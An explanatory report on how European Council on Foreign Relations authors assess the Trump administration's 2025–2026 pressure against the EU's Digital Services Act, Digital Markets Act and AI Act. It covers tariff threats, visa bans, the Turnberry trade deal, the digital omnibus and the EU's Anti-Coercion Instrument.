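# The European Council on Foreign Relations on Trump administration pressure against EU digital rules

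## What did the Trump administration object to in EU digital law, and what did it threaten in 2025?

The European Union adopted three laws between 2022 and 2024 regulating much of the digital economy. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms handle illegal content, systemic risks and transparency. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets competition duties for the largest platforms, and the AI Act regulates artificial intelligence. Most of the companies with the heaviest duties are American. During 2025 the second Trump administration attacked the DSA as censorship and the DMA as discrimination against US business. It threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports, and in December it barred five Europeans from the United States. The European Commission, the EU executive that proposed these laws and does much of the enforcing, replied that the laws were not open to negotiation.

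The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) is a think tank, not an EU body like the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. ECFR (2025) describes its work as independent research on European foreign and security policy. It is a non-profit association based in Berlin, and its *Imprint* attributes every publication to its authors and not to the organisation, so the positions on this dispute are those of people who work or worked there. Tobias Gehrke writes on economic coercion, for instance in *Brussels hold'em* (2025), a brief on the EU's leverage against Trump. José Ignacio Torreblanca, a political scientist, wrote *Big tech, Donald Trump, and "techno-imperialism"* (2025) and *Thrown under the omnibus* (2025), the second with funding from Luminate, a philanthropic organisation. Giorgos Verdi led ECFR's research on technology and wrote *Get over your X*, on European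 dependence on American technology, before moving to the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated market power. In 2026 Gehrke, Torreblanca and their colleague Agathe Demarais wrote *Europe's strategic options to counter US economic coercion under Trump 2.0*.

### What the three laws require

The DSA applies to online intermediaries of all sizes, but its heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platforms must act against illegal content such as hate speech and child sexual abuse imagery, and must explain their moderation decisions, as Nolan (2025) sets out in *Trump administration bars 5 prominent Europeans from the U.S*. They may not target advertising at children, or at anyone by race or religion. Other EU laws and the national laws of member states, not the DSA itself, define what speech is illegal, which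 matters for the dispute over censorship. The Commission supervises the very large platforms, and national regulators supervise the rest. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, according to Armangau and Tadeo in *Europe defends its digital rules after Trump administration targets Breton*.

The DMA binds far fewer companies. It applies only to "gatekeepers", which the Commission designates mainly by size. The thresholds are €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, plus a service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* lists Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance (TikTok's owner), Meta and Microsoft, all designated in September 2023, and Booking, added in May 2024. A gatekeeper must, for example, ask users before combining their personal data across its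 services, and offer those who refuse a version that uses less of it. Only the Commission can fine a gatekeeper under the act, by up to 10% of global turnover, according to TechCentral.ie's *Apple, Meta hit with combined €700m in fines* (2025), and by up to 20% for repeated breaches.

The AI Act places stricter duties on companies whose AI systems pose greater risks. The law-and-security publication Lawfare summarises these duties as transparency and risk assessment, with strict requirements for high-risk uses such as medical devices and facial recognition. Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must also, among other duties, publish a summary of the material used in training. National authorities enforce most of the act, while the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher,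 for prohibited uses of AI, and €15 million or 3% for breaches by model providers. Much of this had not yet taken effect in 2025. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

### The American case and the European reply

Six of the seven gatekeepers have American parent companies, and ByteDance is the exception. The six include Booking.com, which has its headquarters in Amsterdam but belongs to Booking Holdings, a US company. The Commission issued its first DMA fines to Apple and Meta, and its first DSA fine to Elon Musk's X. A remark made during the DMA's drafting also supports the American case. Andreas Schwab, the German member who steered the law through the European Parliament, told the *Financial Times* in 2021 that it should concentrate on the five biggest US companies and should not include a European one merely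 to please President Biden.

Fines on foreign companies can resemble tariffs. A tariff takes money from foreign sellers and spares domestic ones. If a law's thresholds catch almost only foreign companies, and the fines go into the EU's budget, the effect looks similar whatever the legislators intended. Trump's February 2025 memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion*, made this argument when it promised tariffs against any fine or tax "designed to transfer significant funds" from US companies to foreign governments or their favoured firms. *U.S.-EU Tech Tensions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a longstanding view in both US parties that EU regulation of American technology companies is inherently discriminatory. Some Europeans partly agree. Meyers (2025) writes in *Can European tech regulation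 survive Trump 2.0* that most of the EU's recent digital laws have disproportionately affected US technology giants.

The objection about speech is that European law affects what Americans read and write at home. The First Amendment protects a good deal of speech that European countries prohibit, including some hate speech. A platform that applies the same content rules worldwide, and faces fines based on its worldwide turnover, has a reason to remove content everywhere if it is illegal in Europe. The best example is a letter that Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, published in August 2024, shortly before Musk interviewed Trump live on X. Breton reminded Musk of X's duties under the DSA and mentioned that the broadcast might spread harmful content. The Commission later said that Breton had not agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president, Ursula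 von der Leyen.

European officials reply, first, that the criteria don't mention nationality. The Jacques Delors Centre's *Why the DSA is not up for negotiation* stresses that both acts apply to every platform operating in the EU. Enforcement of the DSA supports this better than the list of gatekeepers does. In May 2025 the Commission opened proceedings against the pornography sites Stripchat, XVideos, XNXX and Pornhub over the protection of minors, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025). The companies that run those sites have their EU seats in Cyprus and the Czech Republic. Zalando, a fashion retailer from Berlin, has been on the list of very large platforms since 2023 and went to court to be removed. Torreblanca pointed out in January 2025 that the digital rules had passed the Parliament by 539 votes to 54, a majority far too broad for them to be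 a project of the European left, and that TikTok was under scrutiny along with X and Meta.

The DMA's text does not discriminate against American companies, but its obligations fall overwhelmingly on them, so whether the law is discriminatory depends on which test one applies. The stronger European argument is that this happens because Americans own the largest platforms, and that US authorities have acted against the same companies. Scott (2025), in *Trump Squares Off with Brussels Over its Digital Rulebook*, notes that European competition cases against Google, Meta and Apple resemble lawsuits by the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. A European competitor of similar size that escaped designation would settle the matter in Washington's favour. None exists, so critics argue instead that the EU set the thresholds to spare its own smaller firms. Schwab's remark lends this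 some support but does not prove it, because a law against entrenched platforms would start with the biggest ones anyway.

The censorship charge fits the DSA's actual penalties poorly, since the fine on X concerned transparency rather than the removal of posts, though it fits Breton's letter better. Velliet (2026), in *Trump II and Digital Governance*, a study for the French institute Ifri, advises European officials to explain precisely that the DSA requires transparency, not censorship, and to avoid even the appearance of discriminatory enforcement.

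### The AI Act's share of the pressure

The Trump administration objected to the AI Act much less than to the DMA and the DSA. *The EU must keep digital policy off the table*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, listed what appeared to be Trump's biggest demands on technology. Europe was to drop its digital services taxes and the DMA, and to water down the DSA and the AI Act. But the February memorandum does not mention artificial intelligence, and Trump's August threat did not mention any AI law. When the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, offered relief on steel tariffs in November, he named only the DMA and the DSA.

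The administration also objected to AI regulation. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, but the European laws he singled out were the DSA and the EU's privacy regulation. In April, Bloomberg reported, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing its draft code of practice for general-purpose models. This was ordinary lobbying, with no tariff threat attached. Timing probably explains much of this milder response. In 2025 the Commission could not yet fine providers of general-purpose models, so there was no fine on an American company for the administration to call extortion.

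### From the February memorandum to the December visa bans

Trump signed the memorandum on 21 February 2025. It named tariffs as the response to foreign fines, taxes and regulations that the administration considers discriminatory or disproportionate, but it imposed none. It directed the US Trade Representative to decide whether to reopen Section 301 investigations of digital services taxes in France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows tariffs against foreign practices found unfair to US commerce. The memorandum also directed three senior officials to investigate whether any policy in the EU or Britain pushed American companies to moderate content in ways that undermine free speech, and it called for a way for American businesses to report foreign rules that hurt them.

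Two months later, on 23 April, the Commission issued the first DMA fines, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Apple had restricted app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store, and Meta had not given users a proper choice of a service that uses less of their data, as Munch (2025) explains in *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*. The fines were far below the legal maximum of 10% of yearly revenue; Apple's was roughly 0.15%. The White House nonetheless called them a "novel form of economic extortion", Holland and Singh reported for Reuters. Brian Hughes, a spokesman for the National Security Council, added that the United States would treat such rules as trade barriers, according to The Brussels Times' *White House calls EU fines on Apple and Meta 'extortionate'*. Hughes also mentioned censorship, though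 neither fine concerned speech.

On 28 May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners who, in the administration's view, censor Americans. In *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans*, Rubio (2025) accused foreign officials of acting against US companies and residents where they had no authority. By August the State Department had told its diplomats in Europe to argue for changes to the law, and Scott cited reports that the department was considering visa restrictions on the EU officials who carry it out.

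Trump made his broadest threat of the year on 25 August, days after the EU and the United States published the details of the Turnberry deal, their trade framework with a 15% tariff on most EU goods. In a Truth Social post, he warned every country with digital taxes, "Digital Services Legislation" or "Digital Markets Regulations" to remove them or face substantial additional tariffs. He also threatened to restrict exports of "our Highly Protected Technology and Chips", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*. The post named no country, but its phrases nearly repeat the titles of the DSA and the DMA. The Commission replied that changes to the two laws had never been on the table, as Butler (2025) reported in *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*. Canada had dropped its digital tax in June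 to please Trump, but Britain had kept its 2% tax and still got a trade deal.

The trade balance explains why Washington would answer rules on online services with tariffs on goods. In 2024, Scott notes, the United States had a surplus of $88.6 billion with the EU in services and a deficit of $235.9 billion in goods. A fight over services would put that surplus at risk, whereas a tariff on goods hurts European exporters who have no part in the dispute. CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine* describes this as a general method, in which Washington responds to foreign digital rules with penalties outside the digital sector.

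On 5 September the Commission issued its next fine, €2.95 billion against Google for favouring its own advertising technology over that of competitors. It applied the older ban on abusing a dominant position in Article 102 of the EU treaty, not the DMA. Trump threatened the same day to open a Section 301 case to cancel the penalties. In April a US federal court had found, in a suit brought by the Justice Department, that Google illegally monopolised parts of the same advertising market. If such a fine also counts as discrimination, repealing the DMA would not have removed the grievance.

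On 5 December the Commission issued its first decision finding a breach of the DSA and fined X €120 million (about $140 million). *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) traces the case back to December 2023. The Commission objected to X's blue checkmark, which suggested that X had verified accounts when anyone could pay for one, and to the state of X's public advertising archive. X had also hindered researchers' access to public data. MLex reported that on the same day the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok on advertising transparency. This could be read as proof that the DSA binds Chinese companies too, or as milder treatment of a Chinese company, though TikTok had offered changes and X had not settled. Rubio called the fine an attack on all American platforms and on the American people. Trump said that Europe "has to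 be very careful".

The administration then also targeted European service companies. On 16 December the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, threatened that the US would use "every tool at its disposal" if the EU did not change its treatment of American providers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump administration takes aim at EU over treatment of US tech giants* (2025). He named SAP, Spotify and DHL among the European companies that do well in the US market.

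One week later, on 23 December, the State Department imposed visa bans, the only one of these threats over digital rules that the administration carried out in 2025. It barred Breton and four people from private organisations: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *State Department imposes visa sanctions for alleged censorship* documents that the department used a provision of immigration law on entries with "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences". Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, called Breton the "mastermind" of the DSA and cited the letter to Musk. Breton had left the Commission more than a year before, and the other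 four had never had power to enforce the act, although HateAid is a "trusted flagger", which means platforms must give priority to its reports of illegal content. Ahmed, a permanent resident living in the United States, sued, and a federal judge temporarily forbade the government to detain him.

Rubio said the list could grow if others did not "reverse course". French President Emmanuel Macron called the bans intimidation and coercion against European digital sovereignty, and German Foreign Minister Johann Wadephul called them unacceptable. The Commission asked the US government for clarification and promised to respond "swiftly and decisively" if it had to defend the EU's ability to make and enforce its own rules. It had taken no countermeasures by the end of the year.

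## Why do ECFR authors think that concessions bring more pressure?

ECFR authors base this view mainly on two episodes in 2025. In July the EU accepted a 15% American tariff without retaliating, and four weeks later Trump threatened new tariffs over digital rules. In November the Commission proposed looser rules on AI and privacy, and five days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, demanded changes to the DMA and the DSA. José Ignacio Torreblanca, writing for ECFR, concluded that this administration responds to concessions by demanding much more. Events up to December 2026 support the more modest claim that concessions have not brought the EU relief. Enforcing the rules has also brought threats.

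### The Turnberry deal

The EU negotiated under heavy pressure. In April 2025 Trump announced a 20% tariff on its goods, then cut it to 10% for 90 days to allow talks. In June he doubled the tariffs on steel and aluminium to 50%, and on 12 July he threatened a 30% tariff on EU imports, starting on 1 August. EU governments had approved countermeasures in April, but the Commission suspended them for the talks and later extended the suspension. On 27 July von der Leyen met Trump at his golf resort in Turnberry, Scotland, and accepted a 15% tariff on most EU goods.

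Philipp Reinhold sets out the terms in Verfassungsblog's *Avoiding the Turnberry Trap* (2026). The United States charges 15% or its normal tariff, whichever is higher. Any later tariffs on medicines, semiconductors and timber are capped at 15%, as are those on cars if the EU cuts its own tariffs. Only the normal rate applies to aircraft, generic medicines and basic chemicals. In return, the EU agreed to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods and admit more American seafood and farm products. It also announced purchases of $750 billion of American energy through 2028 and $40 billion of AI chips, and promised to try to make several environmental and corporate-reporting laws less burdensome for American companies. None of this is legally binding. Steel and aluminium tariffs stayed at 50%, and the text did not mention the DSA or the DMA.

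ECFR's *What went wrong in Europe's trade gamble with Trump*, published shortly before the deal, when its outline was already visible, alleges three mistakes. First, the EU had no plan. Ministers rejected a deal like Britain's, which left US tariffs in place, then drifted towards a worse one because member states disagreed about strategy. Second, the EU did not retaliate when the tariffs arrived, so it entered talks where only Europe made concessions, whereas China had escalated first and negotiated afterwards. Third, European officials treated the talks as a routine trade negotiation, slow and technical, while the Americans saw them as setting terms of surrender.

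The author's alternative was to build leverage early. At a minimum, the EU could have immediately applied the €21 billion package of tariffs it had already agreed in response to the steel and aluminium duties. Better still, it could have activated the Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI), its law for countermeasures against economic coercion. The author thought this would have strengthened Europe's negotiating position even if no countermeasures followed.

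ECFR's *Scot-free* (2025), written just after the deal, is similarly critical of the result. It says the deal looks like a capitulation and warns that Trump "rarely keeps his word" and that America might soon return with new demands. But it also concedes several benefits. European exporters pay the same rate as Japanese ones and a much lower rate than most others. The tariff on European cars fell from 27.5%. The two leaders proposed to drop tariffs on chemicals, aerospace and chipmaking equipment, and Europe avoided the 30% tariff and the trade war that might have followed. *Scot-free* argues that a 10% rate like Britain's was never realistic because Europe exports so many manufactured goods to the United States.

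That last admission is hard to reconcile with the earlier alert. If 10% was never available, the ministers who rejected a British-style deal gave up less than *What went wrong* implies. The remaining claim is that early retaliation would have won something better than 15%, and neither author can show this.

China is also a doubtful model for Europe. In *The road to Turnberry*, Baltzan (2025), a former senior adviser to the US Trade Representative, argues that the EU had less leverage than the United States. She notes that European industry depends more on exports to America than American industry depends on exports to any country. European states also rely on the United States for security. European leaders therefore believed that a trade war would turn out worse than the deal. China has no American security guarantee to lose, so it could retaliate without that risk.

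Events proved *Scot-free* right about the deal's stability within a month. Euronews (2025) reported that Trump's August threat over digital rules was more alarming than earlier ones because both sides had already endorsed the deal. Washington also extended its metal tariffs to more products. In January 2026 it threatened tariffs in the dispute over Greenland, and the European Parliament suspended its vote on the deal. When the Parliament approved the EU's side of the deal in March, it required that the EU's tariff cuts start only once the United States had honoured its commitments, and that they expire unless legislators renewed them. Reinhold takes this as a sign that the EU has learnt from the experience. He warns that further concessions in the hope of stability could become a trap, though he thinks that, realistically, only negotiation can soften the tariffs.

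None of this proves that the concession caused the later demands. Trump had complained about European digital rules since February 2025 and had wanted Greenland since his first term, so he might well have made the same threats against an EU that had fought back. But the sequence does show that the deal did not bring the stability the Commission wanted in return for its concession.

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court changed the value of the bargain by ruling that Trump had no legal basis for the general tariffs of April 2025. In hindsight, this strengthens the case for holding out only a little, because the tariffs on cars and metals rest on a different law and survived. The administration also rebuilt the general tariff, first at 10% under a temporary power and then through Section 301, as the law firm Covington explains in *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump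 Administration* (2026).

### The digital omnibus and the steel offer

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published its digital omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws. It proposed changes to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and to laws on data sharing and cybersecurity.

The main proposal for the AI Act was to delay parts of it. The strict duties for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, would instead apply once technical standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market would have until February 2027 to mark the output as machine-made. The Parliament and the member states still had to approve these changes.

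The following Monday, 24 November, Lutnick and Greer, the US Trade Representative, met EU trade ministers in Brussels. Denmark, as chair of the ministers' meetings, had invited them for an update on the trade deal (Eunews, 2025). The Europeans presented the omnibus. Lutnick replied that Washington could lower the steel and aluminium duties, promising a "cool steel and aluminum" agreement, but only if the EU softened its digital rules (Corlin, *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees*, 2025). Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president in charge of competition, called the offer blackmail and said the digital rulebook "is not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg, *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025).

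Torreblanca's *Thrown under the omnibus* bases its argument on a meeting where the Commission offered softer rules in friendly, pro-business language, and Lutnick dismissed the offer and asked for more. Torreblanca sees this as a repeat of Turnberry, with American officials treating a partial concession as a reason to push harder. He then gives three reasons why the omnibus makes Europe easier to coerce.

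Torreblanca first argues that by presenting simpler rules as a cure for slow growth, the Commission accepts the American charge that Europe lags because it regulates too much. He thinks the main causes are the barriers that still divide national markets and the loss of savings and skilled people to the United States. He adds that regulation can help innovation where a few companies dominate a market and keep newcomers out, a situation that competition authorities on both sides of the Atlantic have found in digital markets.

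His next reason is that concessions weaken Europe's appeal as a regulator. He argues that other countries respect the EU model because it puts fundamental rights and social goals above commercial interests, and that the EU loses this respect when it adopts the technology companies' account of the problem. This is more a warning than a finding, since he names no country that has lost interest in European rules.

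The third reason is weak enforcement. Privacy cases stall in Ireland, where many American companies have their European headquarters and, in Torreblanca's view, get gentler treatment. National authorities apply the DSA slowly and unevenly. The Commission has strong powers under the DMA, but political caution towards Washington damages its credibility as an impartial regulator. Torreblanca accepts simplification where rules overlap, but objects to simplifying rules that the EU has hardly enforced, because the EU can only learn which rules need simplifying by enforcing them.

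The omnibus also had European origins, which weakens this argument. It grew out of the report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, delivered in September 2024, two months before Trump's re-election. Draghi listed red tape among the causes of Europe's weak growth, along with the divided internal market, which Torreblanca stresses more. European companies were also pressing for relief, and von der Leyen had already set her commissioners a target of cutting red tape by at least 25% for companies in general and 35% for smaller ones. Torreblanca reports all this himself and agrees that overlapping duties cost European firms time and money. The Commission would probably have proposed something similar without American pressure.

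The omnibus also left unchanged the two laws Washington objected to most, the DMA and the DSA. Lutnick asked for changes to both, but the administration had been attacking them for months. He was repeating an old demand rather than increasing his demands after a concession. The episode is good evidence that the omnibus won no goodwill, but much weaker evidence that it provoked more pressure. Torreblanca argues more convincingly that Commission officials who have agreed that regulation holds back innovation will find it harder to defend the DMA when Lutnick says the same about it.

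Environmental law fits his inch and yard more closely. At Turnberry the EU promised to try to reduce the burden that its carbon border tax puts on American companies. The tax is a charge on imports whose production emits a lot of carbon dioxide. Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade* reports that by October 2026 Greer's office was nevertheless examining whether the tax harmed American producers. But the inquiry also covered European proposals to widen the tax, which could also explain why it was opened.

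### The Google fine and the threats of 2026

In the spring of 2026 the Commission tried talking without conceding. Greer confirmed in April that his government was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever", according to *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. The paper already included plans in case the talks failed. Greer told a congressional committee that he hoped for "outcomes" from the EU, South Korea and Australia, The Korea Times (2026) reported. But Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said, "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation, but we are ready to talk," according to Euronews (2026).

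The talks did not stop enforcement. *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported that on 21 July, 25 members of Congress urged Trump to open trade investigations into the EU's digital rules. Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for placing its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services above those of competitors in search results, and for restricting app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its Play Store. Google had 60 days to comply or face further fines, according to *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (Feng, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

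The fine was less than 0.3% of Alphabet's yearly revenue, again far below the legal maximum. Still, the Commission fined Google during talks with Washington, so it was less timid than Torreblanca had described it eight months earlier.

On the day of the fine, Greer complained that the EU's fines on Google alone now exceeded 2% of the EU budget, more than many member states contribute, and called the decision a threat to stable trade relations. On 24 July, Trump announced an immediate Section 301 investigation into the "robbing" of American companies. He predicted a "substantial" tariff and promised that the penalties "will be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, Associated Press, 2026). ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026) welcomed the announcement, arguing that Europe had ignored every earlier warning.

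However, a Section 301 case opens only when the Trade Representative's office initiates an investigation, not when the president posts about one. The office must also notify interested parties and invite comments before it can impose tariffs. Covington's August list of pending cases did not include one on technology fines, which the firm described as a case that the office "may initiate". It is unclear whether the office formally opened it later in the autumn. Trump could also revive a dormant investigation of European digital services taxes from his first term, according to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*.

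Section 301 threats over digital policy can lead to tariffs, although the one against the EU had produced none by August. The Office of the US Trade Representative opened a case against Brazil in July 2025, partly over digital trade and electronic payments, and imposed a 25% tariff a year later. It finished another case, on goods made with forced labour, in about four and a half months.

The office announced the forced-labour tariffs, which covered 60 economies, on 23 July, the day of the Google fine. The EU got a rate of 10%, while Japan, South Korea and Switzerland got 12.5%. The office had proposed its tariffs weeks before, so the rate is weak evidence of how Washington would have reacted with more time. But the EU had by then been fining American companies for more than a year, and Washington had not treated it worse than Japan.

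In October, the US again warned that it would not lower tariffs on steel and a range of other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA. The Commission relayed this warning to EU governments at a meeting, according to a Politico report that Penfrat (2026) quoted on Mastodon.

A bigger tariff threat followed in November, but on different grounds. USTR (2026) announced Greer's finding that 14 economies, including the EU, had built up excess manufacturing capacity that burdens American commerce. His office proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods and up to 20% on Chinese ones, with comments due by 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). The office had opened the underlying investigations in March, four months before the Google fine, and officials had described them as a way to rebuild the tariffs that the Supreme Court had struck down.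 The proposal gives Washington another tariff to bargain with, although it is not a penalty for the DMA. On 1 December, steel and aluminium duties still reached 50%, according to Euronews' *EU-US trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs hit 50%* (2026).

Enforcement does draw threats, and Torreblanca's commentary calls for more of it without estimating the consequences. But the events of 2026 do not show that weakness is what attracts American pressure. Lutnick asked for softer digital rules in November 2025, just after the Commission had offered to loosen several laws. Washington asked for much the same in October 2026, after the Commission had fined Google. If the demand hardly changes whether Brussels yields or enforces, it probably reflects what American companies want more than how firm the EU looks. That counts against the idea that concessions invite further demands, but it also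 gives the EU little reason to concede.

A direct test would require the Commission to relax the DMA in exchange for lower steel tariffs and see whether Washington kept its side of the deal. This trade would be risky even if ECFR's authors are wrong about American motives, because the United States could reimpose tariffs much faster than the Commission could restore DMA enforcement. The Commission opened its DMA case against Google in March 2024 and took more than two years to reach a fine, while the forced-labour tariffs took effect within hours of their announcement.

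## How could the EU deter or answer threats against its rules?

In March 2025, before most of these threats, Gehrke proposed that the EU prepare countermeasures in advance and create a way to adopt them within days. The Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI) already lets the EU restrict American services, intellectual property and bids for public contracts, but only after a large majority of governments agree that coercion is taking place. The EU had never used it by October 2026. The main obstacles are political, since governments disagree about how much risk to take and Europe relies on the United States for its defence. Trump's retreat over Greenland in January 2026 suggests that a firm refusal can work, though the ACI may have had little to do with it.

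### The case for deterrence

Gehrke builds *Brussels hold'em* on Trump's remark to Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky in February 2025: "You don't have the cards." Gehrke argues that Trump pushes Europeans around partly because he thinks they have few cards, meaning little leverage, so Europe must be able to threaten damaging retaliation even though it would rather negotiate. He compares this to nuclear deterrence. Nobody gains from a nuclear war, but Europe would be unwise to answer a Russian nuclear threat by promising never to use its own nuclear weapons.

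Gehrke himself raises the objection that Canada and Mexico threatened retaliation and offered concessions, but got tariffs anyway. Trump wants tariffs partly to bring factories home and pay for tax cuts, so retaliation may not dissuade him. Gehrke replies that Trump cares most about power, which doesn't fully answer the objection. But the objection is weaker for digital rules than for tariffs in general. When Trump threatens a tariff to get rid of the DMA, the tariff is at least partly a means to that end, and retaliation might change his mind.

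Gehrke calls Europe's position "mutual asymmetric dependency", a play on mutual assured destruction. Each side depends on the other for different things, so even the weaker side can do serious damage at certain points. The factories that make Nvidia's chips, for example, rely on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Gehrke cites a precedent from 2018, when Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the Commission, took a mix of threats and offers to Washington and dissuaded Trump from escalating a dispute over car tariffs. Gehrke admits that the same approach would probably not be enough now. It is also hard to know whether the threats or the offers persuaded Trump.

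The brief sorts Europe's options into five categories: tariffs and trade; services, intellectual property and digital rules; critical technology and infrastructure; finance; and people-to-people measures, which include sanctions. It scores each option from 1 to 10 for the risk of damage to Europe itself, with 10 the worst. Gehrke calls the scores only indicative and recommends no single measure, because the choice would depend on what Washington did.

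Many of the digital options use existing law. The Commission could penalise American platforms under the DSA and the DMA. National authorities could apply the GDPR's limits on sending personal data abroad, or the EU's cybersecurity rules for 18 critical sectors. Gehrke adds that the EU could use the AI Act and its research programmes against American technology companies. The ACI would allow further restrictions. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, names app stores, cloud services and charges for using European data as possible targets.

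Such measures would hurt Europeans too. Berggren, of Sweden's National Board of Trade, cites ECFR's list in *Five Priorities if Trump's Trade War Goes Digital* and warns that ending the GDPR decision that lets data flow freely to the United States would harm the EU's own digital trade. The Board found that companies using cloud services tend to export more, though that may partly reflect the kind of company that buys them. Still, many European exporters rely on American cloud services and could not replace them quickly.

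### What the Anti-Coercion Instrument allows

*Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), the legal text of the ACI, defines economic coercion as interference by a non-EU country in the "legitimate sovereign choices" of the EU or a member state. The country must apply, or threaten to apply, a measure affecting trade or investment in order to prevent, end, change or obtain a particular act by the EU or a member state. A threat must be credible, and a measure must have a serious impact.

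The Commission and the Council, where national ministers vote, must also consider five factors:

- how severe, frequent and broad the measure is;
- whether the country has a pattern of such interference, including against other countries;
- how far it encroaches on EU or national sovereignty;
- whether it acts on a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised;
- whether it first made a serious attempt to settle the matter through negotiation or adjudication.

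The procedure requires two qualified-majority votes, each needing the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

| Step | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the measure | Commission | Normally up to 4 months |
| Find that coercion exists | Council, by qualified majority | 8 weeks, normally 10 at most |
| Consult the other country and assess whether to respond | Commission | Normally up to 6 months |
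| Adopt countermeasures | Commission, if a committee of member states approves by qualified majority | No fixed limit |
| Start countermeasures | Commission sets the date | Normally within 3 months |

A case that took the maximum normal time at every stage would last about 15 months, not counting the committee's work. A determined EU could move much faster. But if the committee reaches no majority for or against, the Commission cannot act.

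The EU has many possible countermeasures. It can raise tariffs, limit imports and exports, and restrict services, investment or access to its financial markets. It can suspend intellectual property protection for the other country's nationals, or their right to profit from that property. It can also exclude that country's suppliers from public procurement or mark down their bids.

American technology companies serve Europe largely through subsidiaries in Ireland and other member states. The regulation allows the EU to restrict services from such foreign-owned or foreign-controlled companies if the other country could otherwise avoid the effect of the countermeasures. However, countermeasures must be proportionate and may not exceed the injury to the EU. The Commission must also consider whether European users have alternative suppliers, which makes cloud computing a difficult target.

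### Did the steel offer count as coercion?

Lutnick's November 2025 offer to lower metal duties in exchange for softer digital rules fits much of the ACI's definition of economic coercion. He spoke for the US government, the duties affect trade, and he wanted the EU to change laws it has a right to keep.

But he threatened nothing new. The United States had already imposed the duties on metal from many countries, for reasons unrelated to digital law. Refusing to lower those tariffs can still count as a measure under the regulation, which defines one as "any action or omission" attributable to another country.

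The purpose is harder to establish. The Commission would have to show that Washington was keeping the duties to change EU law, and not only to protect American steelmakers. In November 2025, though, the duties might well have stayed whatever Brussels did about the DMA. Washington could also reply that trade negotiators routinely offer lower tariffs in return for a change of policy. The EU itself grants some developing countries lower tariffs on condition that they apply labour and human rights conventions.

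The five factors mostly favour the EU. A 50% duty is severe, and the pattern of interference is easy to document, since Canada had dropped its digital tax under similar pressure. Washington had not taken its complaint to an international court or panel. It could claim a concern for free speech, since the regulation lists human rights among its examples of legitimate concerns, but that argument would hardly cover the DMA.

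The steel offer is therefore arguably coercion at best. A clearer case came in June 2026, when Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services, as Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported. He was threatening a new trade measure to stop national laws, which fits the definition almost exactly. Even if the EU had found the steel offer coercive, it might have been allowed little retaliation, because retaliation can't exceed the injury the coercion causes, and nobody could say how much of a 50% duty was due to the DMA.

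### Can the EU retaliate with the DSA and the DMA?

If the Commission fined Google more heavily because Trump had threatened a tariff, the EU could no longer defend its two digital acts as neutral law, and the American complaint of discrimination would be correct. Google could also challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which can annul a decision for misuse of powers.

Some Europeans accept the risk. Vallee and Amiel (2025) argue that the EU should respond to American threats by using the two acts more aggressively, even though legislators did not design them as political tools. *Doubling down, not backing down*, from the European Policy Centre in Brussels, recommends continuing existing investigations and preparing tougher steps, such as banning platforms that don't comply or breaking up monopolies. Enforcement is easier to defend if the investigations would have gone ahead without the threats.

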